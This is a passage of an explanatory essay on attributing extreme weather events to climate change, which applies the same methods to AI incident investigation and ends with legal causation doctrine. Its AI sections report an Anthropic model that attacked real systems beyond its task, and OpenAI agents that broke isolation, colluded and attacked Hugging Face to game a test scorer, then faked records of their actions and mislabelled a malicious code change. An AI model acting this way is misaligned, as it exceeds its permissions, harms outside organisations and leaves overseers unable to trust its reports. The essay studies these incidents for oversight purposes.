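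The Royal Statistical Society's *Climate change attribution of extreme events and trends* (2025) uses temperatures at Heathrow airport as an example. The hottest day of the year passed 35°C in one of the 32 years from 1960 to 1991, and in six of the 33 years from 1992 to 2024. Those counts give a risk ratio of 5.8, but one more hot year in the earlier period would have halved it. A curve fitted to all 65 years gives a probability of passing 35°C of 4.5% in 1975 and 41.5% in 2025. The risk ratio is then 9.2 and the FAR is 0.89, both relative to the climate of 1975, which had already warmed somewhat.

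The Heathrow fit implies that the airport's hottest days warm by about 5°C for every degree of global warming, which is as steep as the Australian trend that Sherman and colleagues found in a simulation without human influence. Cleaner air and the growth of the airport and the city may have added to the warming at Heathrow, and a curve that follows only global temperature can't separate their effects from those of greenhouse gases. The Royal Statistical Society says it assumes that human factors alone explain the difference between the two periods. Under World Weather Attribution's protocol, climate models would have to show a similar trend before anyone attributed the ninefold increase to greenhouse gases.

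## Should one event be explained by its odds or by its causal chain?

The accuracy of a risk ratio depends on climate models, which often simulate winds and storms badly. For such cases, Trenberth, Fasullo and Shepherd (2015), in *Attribution of climate extreme events*, proposed taking the weather pattern as given and asking how warmer air and seas changed its effects. Shepherd (2016), in *A common framework for approaches to extreme event attribution*, called this the storyline approach. He compared it to accident investigation, where several factors usually contribute and investigators assess the role of each.

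Scientists are confident about how heat and moisture change as the climate warms. For example, air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming. They know much less about how warming affects the movement of air, because the changes are small compared with natural variation and differ from one model run to the next. In a storyline study of a flood, they therefore examine where the water came from and whether warm seas added to it, but not whether warming made the storm itself more likely.

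Hurricane Sandy, which flooded parts of New York in 2012, shows how this can work. European forecasters reran their forecast of the storm with average sea temperatures, which were 1°C to 1.5°C cooler along the coast than the actual ones. The storm took nearly the same track in both runs, but the actual temperatures produced stronger winds and 35% more rain. Trenberth and colleagues attribute perhaps a third to a half of the extra warmth in the sea to human activity, so human-caused warming would account for only part of that 35%.

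### The Boulder flood

In September 2013, several days of heavy rain caused severe floods around Boulder, Colorado. Martin Hoerling, a US government meteorologist, and his colleagues concluded that climate change had probably made such rain less likely. The local paper's front page read "Climate change not to blame for 2013 Colorado floods".

Trenberth and colleagues traced the water instead. In August, the sea west of Mexico was above 30°C, which was more than 1°C warmer than normal and made it the hottest patch of ocean in the western hemisphere. Satellites measured enough vapour above it to make 75 millimetres of rain. A very unusual weather pattern then carried a stream of moist air north to Colorado. On 12 and 13 September, Denver had its three highest September readings of water vapour since records began in 1956. Mountains and river channels concentrated the rain.

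Trenberth's group agreed that the weather pattern was rare and that climate change had played no discernible part in it. But they argued that the record moisture and very warm sea "probably would not have occurred without climate change". They also objected that Hoerling's group had used only one model and that it was too coarse to simulate such a stream of moisture realistically.

This account gives a believable mechanism, but it doesn't show how much less rain would have fallen in a cooler world. The same patch of sea had been as warm in earlier El Niño years. Trenberth and colleagues say that a proper storyline study should simulate the event and then change the temperature and moisture, which they didn't do for Boulder. Shepherd describes a study that did this for the extreme 2012 rain in Krymsk, Russia. In that study, the storm system could form only when the Black Sea was above a certain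 temperature.

### What if warming changes the weather pattern too?

Shepherd shows how the two approaches fit together by splitting the probability of an event. If a flood can happen only under a certain weather pattern, then:

P(flood) = P(pattern) × P(flood given the pattern)

A storyline study estimates how warming changed the chance of an event, such as a flood, under a given weather pattern. A probabilistic study tries to estimate the change in the event's overall chance, which also depends on how often the pattern occurs. Suppose that, without warming, the pattern would occur in 10% of years and cause a flood 5% of the time, so the yearly chance of a flood would be 0.5%. If warming doubles the chance of a flood under that pattern to 10%, the yearly chance rises to 1%. But if warming also makes the pattern half as common, the yearly chance stays at 0.5%. The storyline study would find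 a doubling in both cases.

The main objection from the probabilistic side is that looking only at heat and moisture "could overstate the role of anthropogenic climate change". Winsberg, Oreskes and Lloyd (2019) quote this warning in *Severe Weather Event Attribution*. It comes from Peter Stott, who led the study of the 2003 heatwave, and his colleagues. They also pointed to four modelling studies in which changes in air movement worked against the effect of heat and moisture.

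Winsberg and colleagues reply that those four studies depend on the kind of model whose reliability is in dispute. That is a fair point, but if the models can't show that a weather pattern has become rarer, they can't rule that out either. Shepherd recommends assuming no change unless there are strong grounds to expect one, but this is a working assumption, not a finding. A storyline result should therefore always include the words "given this weather pattern", although headline writers will probably drop them.

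van Oldenborgh, van der Wiel and colleagues (2021), in *Pathways and pitfalls in extreme event attribution*, raise a different problem. An extreme event happens when conditions are close to ideal for it, so almost any change to those conditions could weaken it. A simulation with cooler seas might produce a weaker storm just because the seas were different. Shepherd's safeguard is to change the conditions in the opposite direction as well. One study of Sandy found that the hurricane would have been slightly weaker in the climate of 1900 and much stronger in that of 2100. If it had been weaker in both, the result for 1900 would have been poor evidence about warming.

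### The Russian heatwave of 2010

In July 2010, western Russia was more than 5°C hotter than average, and about 55,000 people died. A high-pressure system had stayed over the region for weeks. Scientists led by Randall Dole concluded that the heatwave was "mainly natural in origin". Stefan Rahmstorf and Dim Coumou estimated an 80% probability that the July record would not have occurred without recent warming, and wrote that their results contradicted Dole's.

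*Reconciling two approaches to attribution of the 2010 Russian heat wave* (Otto, Massey and colleagues, 2012) argued that both approaches could be right. It compared 1,600 simulations of the 1960s with 1,200 of the 2000s. A July as hot as that of 2010 occurred about once in 99 years in the 1960s simulations and once in 33 years in the 2000s simulations, so it became three times as likely. But a once-in-33-years July was only about 1°C hotter in the 2000s than in the 1960s. Most of the heat wave's extra 5°C was therefore natural, while about two-thirds of the risk came from the change between the two decades.

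The figures are less certain than the argument. The model's temperatures were about 3°C too high, and Otto and colleagues called their results illustrative because the results depended on how they corrected this error. They also thought Rahmstorf and Coumou should have described their 80% as a fivefold increase in risk. The original wording is easy to misuse. Tandon describes a study that used the 80% to attribute almost 45,000 of the deaths to climate change, which is the same mistake as multiplying Hurricane Harvey's damage by its FAR.

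Otto's group settled the dispute by separating the size of the event from its frequency, and both of their figures came from the same simulations. A storyline study of the heatwave could still produce a different estimate of the size. In one led by the climate researcher Linda van Garderen, the heatwaves of 2003 and 2010 would have been 2.5°C to 4°C cooler without climate change. Her baseline was a world without climate change rather than the 1960s, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But if warming added that much heat in Russia, calling the heatwave "mainly natural" would be hard to defend.

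### False alarms and missed effects

Lloyd and Oreskes (2018), in *Climate Change Attribution*, ask why the storyline proposal met such a hostile reception. Some scientists saw it as weakening standards. Lloyd and Oreskes think storyline studies may overstate the human contribution and probabilistic studies may understate it. In their view, neither approach is right or wrong in itself, because people worry more about overestimating harm in some situations and about underestimating it in others.

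The usual probabilistic study starts by assuming that climate change had no effect, then looks for evidence against that assumption. Trenberth and colleagues think this approach misses too many effects, since scientists already know the climate has warmed. They examined a collection of 22 papers on the extreme weather of 2013. More than two-thirds focused on air movement and generally found little or no human influence. None of the eight studies of heavy rain or snow analysed where the moisture had come from.

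Stott's group worries more about false alarms, which could lead governments to spend money preparing for the wrong events. Winsberg and colleagues answer that failing to prepare for a real threat also does harm. Both harms are real, but a scientist who chooses a method because of them should tell readers. Otherwise, readers can't tell a finding about the weather from a judgement about which mistake would be worse.

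A storyline study can find that warming made an event less severe. One study that Shepherd cites found that Europe's cold winter of 2010 was warmer than the same winds would have made it in the past.

### Forecasts as a middle way

Researchers can also choose how much of the weather to hold fixed. For example, they can use a weather forecasting model, which simulates extremes in more detail than a climate model. Tandon describes how Nicholas Leach and his colleagues did this for the June 2021 heatwave in the Pacific north-west of North America, which broke some local records by more than 6°C.

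Leach's team started its forecasts at different times before the peak. A forecast that started three days ahead reproduced the heatwave closely, as a storyline study needs. Forecasts that started two to four months ahead no longer resembled it much, so they were closer to a probabilistic study. The team concluded that climate change had made the heatwave 1.3°C hotter and eight times as likely. World Weather Attribution, using its usual method, had estimated that climate change made it at least 150 times as likely. For heat this far outside the historical range, the 1.3°C is probably the safer figure to quote.

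The first such analysis published before the event came in September 2018, when a team estimated the effect of climate change on Hurricane Florence before the storm reached North Carolina. The researchers later found that faults in their simulations without climate change had made the effect look too large, and Trenberth called the study "a bit of a disaster".

### The AI model that stopped

Reading one AI transcript closely gives a storyline, while counting how often an action occurs over many reruns gives a probability. The two methods gave very different impressions of Anthropic's internal research model, which stopped its attack when it recognised a real company.

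The transcript shows how one step led to the next. The model had no way to abandon the task when its target shut down. It wrongly decided that the internet was a replica, then mistook neighbouring systems for other competitors' targets and attacked some of them. It recognised the company more than 400 actions after the first break-in.

Anthropic tested several of these links by resampling. When given a penalty-free way to end the task, the model ended it in every replay within four turns of finding its target gone. When Anthropic replayed the model's deliberation about the internet, it reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time. When the real company's name was replaced with an invented one, the model never stopped.

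So recognising a real company does explain why the model stopped in the original run, although it stopped in only 5.5% of the unedited replays. The formula for the flood helps to show why both findings can be true:

P(stop) = P(realises the target is real) × P(stops after realising)

The second term seems to be high. When Anthropic began the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, the model stopped in every replay. A neutral opening raised the stopping rate only to 14%, so the interruption itself explains little of the effect. The first term must then be low, unless the inserted statement had a much stronger effect than the model's own realisation would have.

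The model's answers to questions fit this explanation. In 225 of 300 answers, it indicated that it would not proceed against real targets, but in 210 of those it carried on with the task, usually by arguing that the targets were simulated or by narrowing its scope. Bad luck alone also does not explain why it failed to realise that it was on the real internet. A separate instance judged that 66% of the evidence from the deliberation pointed to the real internet, while the model's own reasoning had treated only 31% as pointing there.

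The 5.5% figure is also limited because it covers only ten actions. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each set of ten actions, it would have an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions and a 94% chance within 500. If its decisions were instead closely linked, so that a replay that began badly stayed bad, most replays might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

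The starting point matters, as it does in Leach's forecasts, because a replay from just before the model stopped begins with its mistaken belief already in place. Rerunning the exercise from the beginning would show how often the model reaches that point.

In weather attribution, critics mostly fear that storylines will raise false alarms. In this AI incident, the storyline led to a missed effect, because Anthropic's July report treated the model's decision to stop as somewhat reassuring. Climate scientists can base a storyline on the physics of moist air, but someone reading a transcript has no comparable law for predicting what a model will do and has to rely much more on the model's own account.

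### Developers, courts and forecasters

A developer needs both kinds of explanation. The causal chain suggests what to repair, such as giving the model a way to quit when its target disappears. The odds show whether the repair works. At 5.5%, they also show that the developer can't count on the model to stop by itself.

A court deciding who should pay for the break-in mainly needs the causal chain, because the victim suffered one particular attack. Shepherd likewise suggests storylines could be useful for liability. The fact that the model stopped helps establish how much damage it did, even if it would usually have carried on. The reruns could help establish whether the developer should have known the model was dangerous.

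Someone forecasting next year's incidents, such as an insurer or a regulator, needs the odds, and replays of one transcript provide only part of them. They also need to know how often models will reach real systems by accident. If better isolation halves these accidents, but new models are twice as likely to attack once they reach a real system, the expected number of attacks stays the same.

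## How did weather attribution become routine, and could AI incident analysis follow?

In the 1990s, climate scientists asked about a flood usually said that nobody could attribute a single event to climate change. Since 2024, Canada's environment ministry has published attribution results for heatwaves as a routine service, usually within about a week. The ministry can work that fast because other scientists had spent two decades developing and testing the calculation. Investigators of AI incidents have no standard method yet, and each investigation so far has had its own terms.

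### A question with an answer

Myles Allen's 2003 commentary "Liability for climate change" asked whether flood victims could ever sue over past emissions. Van Oldenborgh and colleagues credit Allen with shifting the question from whether climate change caused an event to how it affected the event's probability, which scientists can answer.

Allen also suggested how a court might use the answer, though that proposal has held up much less well than the reworded question. He argued that if emissions had made a flood ten times as likely, a court could attribute 90% of the damage to them. Critics later objected to the same calculation, multiplying damage by the FAR, when it was applied to Hurricane Harvey.

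Scientists also needed enough computing power to simulate rare events many times. For a 2011 study of the floods in England and Wales in autumn 2000, Pardeep Pall, Allen and their colleagues ran several thousand simulations on volunteers' home computers. In two out of three cases, emissions raised the risk of such floods by more than 90%.

Long weather records gave climate scientists something to check their simulations against. According to van Oldenborgh and colleagues, the first studies relied on simulations alone, and scientists later realised that warming had become strong enough for them to compare the simulated change with an observed trend.

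Accepted physics was probably the most important reason weather attribution became routine. Physicists had worked out how greenhouse gases trap heat long before anyone tried to explain a particular flood, so scientists had good reasons to trust simulations of a world without emissions.

### From scattered papers to yearly reports

In 2012 the American Meteorological Society published its first yearly collection of attribution studies, covering six extreme events of 2011. The reports grew quickly. The report on 2016 was the first in which scientists concluded that an event could not have happened without human influence, and they did so in three studies. But in about a third of the papers in the first six reports, scientists found no clear human influence. Because scientists had a regular place to publish such results, the field was harder to dismiss as a search for bad news.

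The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed weather attribution methods in 2016. Their committee concluded that scientists could now make and defend quantitative statements about some kinds of event. It had the most confidence in results for heat and cold, and little in those for wildfires and severe thunderstorms. It also recommended using systematic criteria to choose which events to study.

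In its latest full assessment, from 2021, the IPCC called it an established fact that human emissions have made some extremes more frequent or more intense. The IPCC also judged that some recent heat extremes would have been extremely unlikely without human influence.

### How World Weather Attribution works

Most accounts say World Weather Attribution began in 2014, when the US non-profit Climate Central set it up with scientists in several countries. Van Oldenborgh and colleagues, who belong to the group, say it began in 2015. Friederike Otto of Imperial College London now leads the group.

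The group's published protocol has eight steps. The first, the trigger, determines whether the group does a study, and the middle steps define the event and calculate how its odds have changed. In 2021 the trigger criteria were at least 100 deaths, at least a million people affected, or at least half of the population affected. For heatwaves and cold spells, the group uses indirect measures because nobody can count the deaths in time. Philip and colleagues write that scientists should select events by the severity of their impacts and never by the expected result.

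An event that passes the trigger also has to be feasible to study. The team checks whether suitable methods exist, whether climate models can represent the event, and whether it has local partners, enough observations, and the staff and time for all eight steps. It records why it did or didn't go ahead. The group sometimes also takes requests, for example from a national weather service.

The seventh step is to assess vulnerability and exposure, meaning who was in harm's way and how well prepared they were. After the summer of 2003, Paris and Barcelona introduced plans for hot weather, and excess deaths from heat more than halved. In cities without such plans, these deaths stayed the same or rose somewhat. A study that left out vulnerability and exposure could attribute a change to the climate when it came from better preparation.

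The last step is to communicate the results, often within weeks of the event. The group does rapid studies only on types of event it already has experience with, and does slower studies to gain experience with other types.

Some studies find that climate change had little or no effect. When São Paulo ran short of water in 2014 and 2015, the group's researchers mainly blamed population growth and rising water use. After floods in the Italian region of Emilia-Romagna in May 2023, they found that climate change played a limited role at most. Other results are inconclusive, meaning that the evidence can't distinguish a large effect from none. In its review of 2025, the group counted 157 events that met its criteria and had studied 22 of them in depth. Climate change had made 17 of these more severe or more likely, and the results for the other five were inconclusive.

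### Complaints about the group

The complaint about selection is correct, and the group makes it too. Van Oldenborgh and colleagues give the example of spring floods from melting snow, which England had in 1947 but has not had recently. Nobody does an attribution study of a flood that no longer happens, so a collection of studies misses the events that warming has made rarer. People also ask about climate change mostly when they already suspect a link. Even if each study is unbiased, the set as a whole is biased, so the 17 out of 22 is not an estimate of how much of the world's extreme weather is due to climate change.

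Other critics object that the group publishes before peer review. The group replies that its methods have passed peer review and that its results have changed little when it later submitted the studies to journals. Storm Desmond, which flooded northern England and southern Scotland in December 2015, is a useful test of this reply. A week after the flooding, scientists estimated that climate change had made such rain about 40% more likely, with a range of 5% to 80%. In 2018 Otto and her colleagues repeated the analysis with more weather stations and another climate model. Their new best estimate was 59%, but the range was wider and included the possibility of no effect. The rapid estimate was roughly right, but its range was too narrow.

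For the June 2021 heatwave in North America, the group's peer-reviewed paper kept its rapid estimate that climate change had made the event at least 150 times as likely and about 2°C hotter. Leach's forecasts gave much lower figures. Peer review may therefore confirm an estimate even when another method would give a very different one.

Roger Pielke Jr., an American political scientist, argues that such studies serve advocacy and lawsuits. Some of the group's own statements support his argument. Van Oldenborgh and colleagues list three uses of rapid studies, one of which is to increase support for cutting emissions by making climate change feel more immediate. Otto has said that scientists first proposed event attribution with the courts in mind. In 2023 Multnomah County in Oregon sued oil companies over the 2021 heatwave, relying partly on attribution research.

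Scientists who want a particular answer can still get it right, but readers have good reason to want protection against that motive. The best protection the group offers is a protocol it published in advance, which lets a hostile reader check whether the group followed its own rules.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

The outside investigation closest to this in AI is METR's study of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI agreed to it on 29 July 2026, about two weeks after the attack ended. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the investigators found and the conditions they worked under. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

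The agreement covered seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned, and whether they worked together or concealed their actions. OpenAI first allowed the investigators two days on its premises, then invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data, for a total of six days. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

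The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which each had to break into a program through one specified flaw. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks can't be solved this way. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and less to steal answers. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers, but held back because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail anyone who had not used the specified flaw. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents were mistaken about the chance of getting caught, not about whether the attack was allowed.

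The case for misalignment in the narrow sense is stronger here than in any of Anthropic's incidents. The ExploitGym instructions, unlike Anthropic's prompts, made clear which approach the agent had to use. Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined it because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they tended to help their "peers".

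Other influences were more innocent. Impossible tasks led the agents to look for ways to cheat. Agents received assignments from other agents and may have taken them for legitimate instructions. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the agents' training had sometimes taught them to collaborate. The investigators could not follow this up because it was outside the agreed scope.

METR found faked records of the agents' own actions in at least 96 transcripts. All of these were small, obvious tests, though a more skilful fake would have been harder to spot. In the cases METR saw, the agents wrote about fooling the automatic scorer but never about fooling people. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) goes further than this evidence by describing the agents as hiding their behaviour from the company's human workers.

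### How much the METR findings can bear

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had since deactivated. The investigators couldn't query it, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either. So nobody could rerun it with edited evidence, which Anthropic was able to do with Mythos 5. The finding on motive comes from what the agents wrote and did.

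Relying on a chain of thought is a weakness here, since Anthropic did so in July and later regretted it. But the evidence is better this time because the agents' messages to one another and their work before the attack also point to the scorer. Most of their activity on the message board in the day and a half before the attack went into ways of fooling the scorer.

A second weakness is that AI did most of the reading. The transcripts were too long for three people, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model whose copies made up the other 5% of the attackers. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described the change as harmless. The AI analyst didn't say that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI analyst to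 review the case, it suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too worrying. Wijk told The Indian Express (*After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*) that the AI analysis was above all "very credulous". This error would tend to make the agents look better than they were, so it doesn't weaken the finding that they knew they were out of bounds, but the investigators may have missed worse behaviour.

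The scope is the most serious limit. In July METR had published its own list of what such an investigation should cover. The agreement with OpenAI left out three items on that list: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training produced the behaviour. Without these, investigators can describe one event well but can't say much about the tendency behind it. The agreement also excluded the agents' use of similar message boards during training since May, and their later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

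Wijk and colleagues also write that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Readers who believe them may still prefer an investigator whose access doesn't depend on developers' invitations.

### The investigation of Anthropic

METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. According to Anthropic, METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the four incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The first term is eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary.

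In October, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* described the investigation as under way. Eight weeks from Anthropic's announcement of 9 September ended in early November, but METR does not seem to have published any findings on the incidents by the middle of that month. It did publish a report on 5 November about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* makes clear that this was separate work. Until METR reports on the incidents, the conclusion that the models showed biased reasoning and recklessness remains Anthropic's judgement of its own models.

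The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has gone further with the incident in its own tests of Mythos 5. It published an incident report on 4 August and a second, independent report on 23 October, the same day as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the 43 test runs. The other 34 runs are also useful because researchers need them to calculate a rate, which they can't do from a single transcript. AISI is independent of Anthropic, but it had deliberately given the model internet access, so it has an interest in how much of the blame falls on the test setup.

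### A protocol for AI incidents

An AI version of the weather protocol could keep all eight steps. The right-hand column is an untested suggestion.

| Step in the weather protocol | Possible version for AI incidents |
|---|---|
| 1. Trigger | A model enters a real system without the owner's permission, or does harm above a fixed level |
| 2. Event definition | State which action counts, and from which point in the transcript the replays start |
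| 3. Observed trend | Count how often this model and earlier ones did the same in recorded runs |
| 4. Model evaluation | Check that unedited replays behave like the original run |
| 5. Attribution | Rerun with each suspected cause changed, at several strengths |
| 6. Synthesis | Combine the results, and give no verdict if they conflict |
| 7. Vulnerability and exposure | Ask which missing safeguards let the action do damage |
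| 8. Communication | Publish the result, whatever it is |

The trigger for an investigation should not mention misalignment. The published cases will make models look worse than they are if a developer investigates only when it already suspects the model, and better than they are if it stops investigating once it finds a faulty test environment. A rule based on harm or unauthorised access would have covered the Hugging Face attack and all four of Anthropic's incidents without anyone having to guess the cause first.

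Step 5 is the part that could most easily become routine. Philip and colleagues left storylines out of their protocol because they are hard to automate and take a researcher's judgement to interpret. Reading AI transcripts is also hard to automate and takes judgement, as METR's trouble with its AI analysts shows. But a computer can count how often a model repeats an action after an edit. AI investigators can already frame their question in terms of probabilities, and they have enough computing power to rerun a model hundreds of times. They lack a theory that predicts what a model will do, and they lack long records because developers replace their models every few months.

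It would also help to follow the weather group's rule of doing rapid studies only of familiar kinds of event. This kind of AI incident was not familiar in July 2026, so under that rule Anthropic would have used its first report to describe what happened and notify the victims. It would have left the cause for later, and so would not have had to withdraw anything in September.

### Access and independence

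Investigators need the model as well as the transcripts. Deactivating a dangerous model after an incident may be sensible, but the developer should keep a sealed copy for tests. Aircraft operators have a similar duty to preserve wreckage.

Outsiders' access still varies by case. In November OpenAI announced assessments of its models by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that each organisation has different terms. Apollo will work inside the company for four months, but OpenAI will choose which staff it can speak to. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so its tone warrants some caution, but these details come from the announcements.

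Developers have also kept some control over what evaluators publish. For example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). However, Anthropic made no redactions to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

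Money is also a problem. Anthropic's first "embedded evaluator", an outside expert with access like an employee's, is the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the labs they assess. METR set a better example by refusing payment for the Hugging Face investigation, although free access to the developer's product also has value.

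Before they start, investigators should commit to publishing findings of "no evidence of misalignment". They also need to distinguish a null result from an inconclusive one. If a model behaves no worse in hundreds of replays than a careful model would, that is evidence against misalignment, but finding nothing shows very little if the investigators couldn't run the model.

### Proposals for a permanent investigator

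In September 2026 Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI proposed a US federal body to investigate serious AI incidents. Common Dreams reports that they modeled it on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and can compel companies to hand over evidence. The new body could demand documents and testimony, examine the AI systems and bring in outside experts such as METR. It would investigate only when clear triggers were met, and would limit each investigation to the incident itself. The law would protect some confidential information.

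They are right that investigations currently depend on consent. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face incident had OpenAI's permission. But confining each investigation to one incident could repeat the main fault of OpenAI's agreement with METR. The investigating body would need permission to examine other runs of the same model to determine whether the incident was a single accident or part of a tendency.

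No such body seems to exist yet. The Indian Express describes two bipartisan bills in Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which would create a framework for independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. Neither appears to have become law. The large AI companies voluntarily committed to outside auditors in an accord they signed at the White House in September.

US law bars the use of NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, although courts can use the facts the agency's investigators collect. Airlines can therefore help find the cause of a crash with less fear that the agency's conclusions will decide who pays damages. Weather attribution grew out of a question about liability, and its scientists still have to answer suspicions that they work for one side in court. An AI investigator could avoid some of that suspicion if Congress separated the investigation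 of causes from decisions about liability when it created the investigator.

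## Does proof that something can cause harm prove that it did?

When people sue over an illness they blame on a drug or chemical, US courts divide the question of cause in two. *General causation* is whether the substance can cause that kind of illness, and *specific causation* is whether it caused this claimant's illness. A claimant has to prove both. A drug may injure some patients' livers without having caused a particular patient's liver injury.

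Science mostly helps to establish general causation, which means that something can cause a given harm. The federal judges' handbook on such evidence is the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition* (Kagan, Kaye and colleagues), published on 31 December 2025. Its chapter *Reference Guide on Toxicology* (Eaton, Goldstein and Henifin, 2025) says that laboratory studies can show that a chemical is capable of causing a disease, but by themselves rarely show that it caused one person's disease. Exceptions include a patient with a very high level of lead or carbon monoxide in the blood. Studies of human populations have the same limit, because epidemiology focuses on general causation, as *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011) explains in the previous edition. Claimants usually try to get from the group to the individual by arithmetic or by having a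 doctor rule out the other possible causes.

### The doubling-of-risk rule

In a civil case, the claimant has to show that the claim is more likely than not to be true, which means a probability above 50%. If exposure to a chemical more than doubles the risk of a disease, the fraction of attributable risk (FAR) is above one half, and many courts accept that the exposure probably caused an exposed patient's disease. For example, if 10 in every 1,000 people develop the disease without exposure, the risk has more than doubled when over 20 in every 1,000 exposed people develop it.

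| Risk ratio | Cases per 1,000 exposed people | Extra cases | FAR | Result if the rule is the only test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 15 | 5 | 0.33 | All 15 lose |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | All 20 lose |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | 0.67 | All 30 win |

At a ratio of 1.5, five people whom the chemical made ill get no compensation, and nobody can tell which five they are. At a ratio of 3, ten people who would have fallen ill anyway get full compensation, and nobody can identify them either.

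*Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (Kozinski, 1995) gives the best-known statement of the rule, in an opinion for the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Two children with limb defects had sued the maker of Bendectin, a morning sickness drug their mothers had taken. About one baby in 1,000 has a limb defect even when the mother did not take Bendectin, so the children had to show that the rate was more than two in 1,000 when she did, which none of their statistical experts claimed.

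Most of the other experts would testify only that Bendectin was "capable of causing" birth defects, which the court held was not enough. One expert, Dr. Palmer, would say that the drug had injured these two children, but he could not explain how he had ruled out other possible causes, and the court excluded his testimony.

The children did not have to explain how Bendectin causes defects. Kozinski wrote that if 50 people who have only a restaurant in common get food poisoning on the same night, it is reasonable to blame the food, even if nobody can test it. He conceded that the rule would be unjust to some injured people, but thought compensating everyone who might have been affected would be unfair in the opposite way.

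*Daubert* is a rather easy case for the rule. Every published study had already concluded that Bendectin does not cause birth defects, so the children would probably have lost on general causation too. Kozinski also overstated the point when he wrote that a risk ratio below two "actually tends to disprove legal causation". A ratio of 1.8 gives a probability of 44%, which other evidence about the claimant could easily raise above 50%. He allowed for this in a footnote. If smoking and drinking both cause a birth defect, a smoker who never drinks should be compared with other non-drinkers, and her risk ratio may then be above two although the published ratio for smokers is only 1.5.

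Defence lawyers had already taken up the argument from the first edition of the judges' manual in 1994, according to Tortini, a blog by the defence lawyer Nathan Schachtman. But the rule can also help claimants. Tortini reports that in *Cooper*, a California case about the diabetes drug Actos and bladder cancer, the claimant's expert relied on studies with hazard ratios (a measure similar to the risk ratio) of 2.54 to 6.97. Those figures correspond to probabilities of 61% to 86%. The court held that such studies could be used to prove specific causation.

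### Why the true probability may be higher

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have argued since the late 1980s that the rule rests on a mistake. The FAR includes only extra cases, so it leaves out people who would have fallen ill eventually but fell ill sooner because of the exposure.

At a risk ratio of 1.5, five of the 15 cases are extra, and the other ten people would have had the disease at some point anyway. But if the chemical brought the disease forward by ten years in six of those ten, it harmed 11 of the 15 patients (73%), although a study that only counted cases at the end would still give an FAR of 0.33. The FAR can also be too low if a chemical protects some people and harms others. If it prevents four of the ten background cases and causes nine new ones, the total is again 15, and it caused nine of them (60%).

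If the study is otherwise sound, the FAR is therefore a minimum. A ratio of 3 supports a typical claimant's case, but a ratio of 1.5 does not show that the chemical probably wasn't the cause. Greenland and Robins concluded that no one can work out the true probability from population data alone, because very different biological processes would produce the same counts.

Schachtman disputes how much this matters. In *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015), on his blog Tortini, he points out that epidemiologists can calculate the risk ratio separately for each period after exposure. This helps, because if the risk triples in the years when the claimant fell ill, a lifetime average of 1.5 is the wrong figure to use. But the ratio for the shorter period would still give only a minimum for the probability that the exposure caused the illness. In another post, Schachtman accepts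 that Greenland's objections could be true, but replies that claimants have the burden of proof. That is a good reason for a claimant with no evidence of earlier onset to lose, but it doesn't show that the probability is low.

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of US law called Restatements, which courts often follow. The commentary to section 28 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010) advises courts against a fixed requirement of doubled risk. If there is adequate evidence of general causation, it would let both sides bring other evidence about the individual claimant. This seems the better rule because the FAR leaves out so much.

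### Differential diagnosis in court

Evidence about the individual usually comes from a doctor's testimony based on *differential diagnosis*. Wong, Gostin and Cabrera (2025), in *Reference Guide on Medical Testimony*, explain that doctors use this term for a list of diseases that could explain the symptoms, while courts use it for a method of finding the cause of a known disease. The testifying doctor first "rules in" every plausible cause and then "rules out" the less likely ones until one remains. Treating doctors seldom need to do this, because they can often choose a treatment without knowing what caused the disease.

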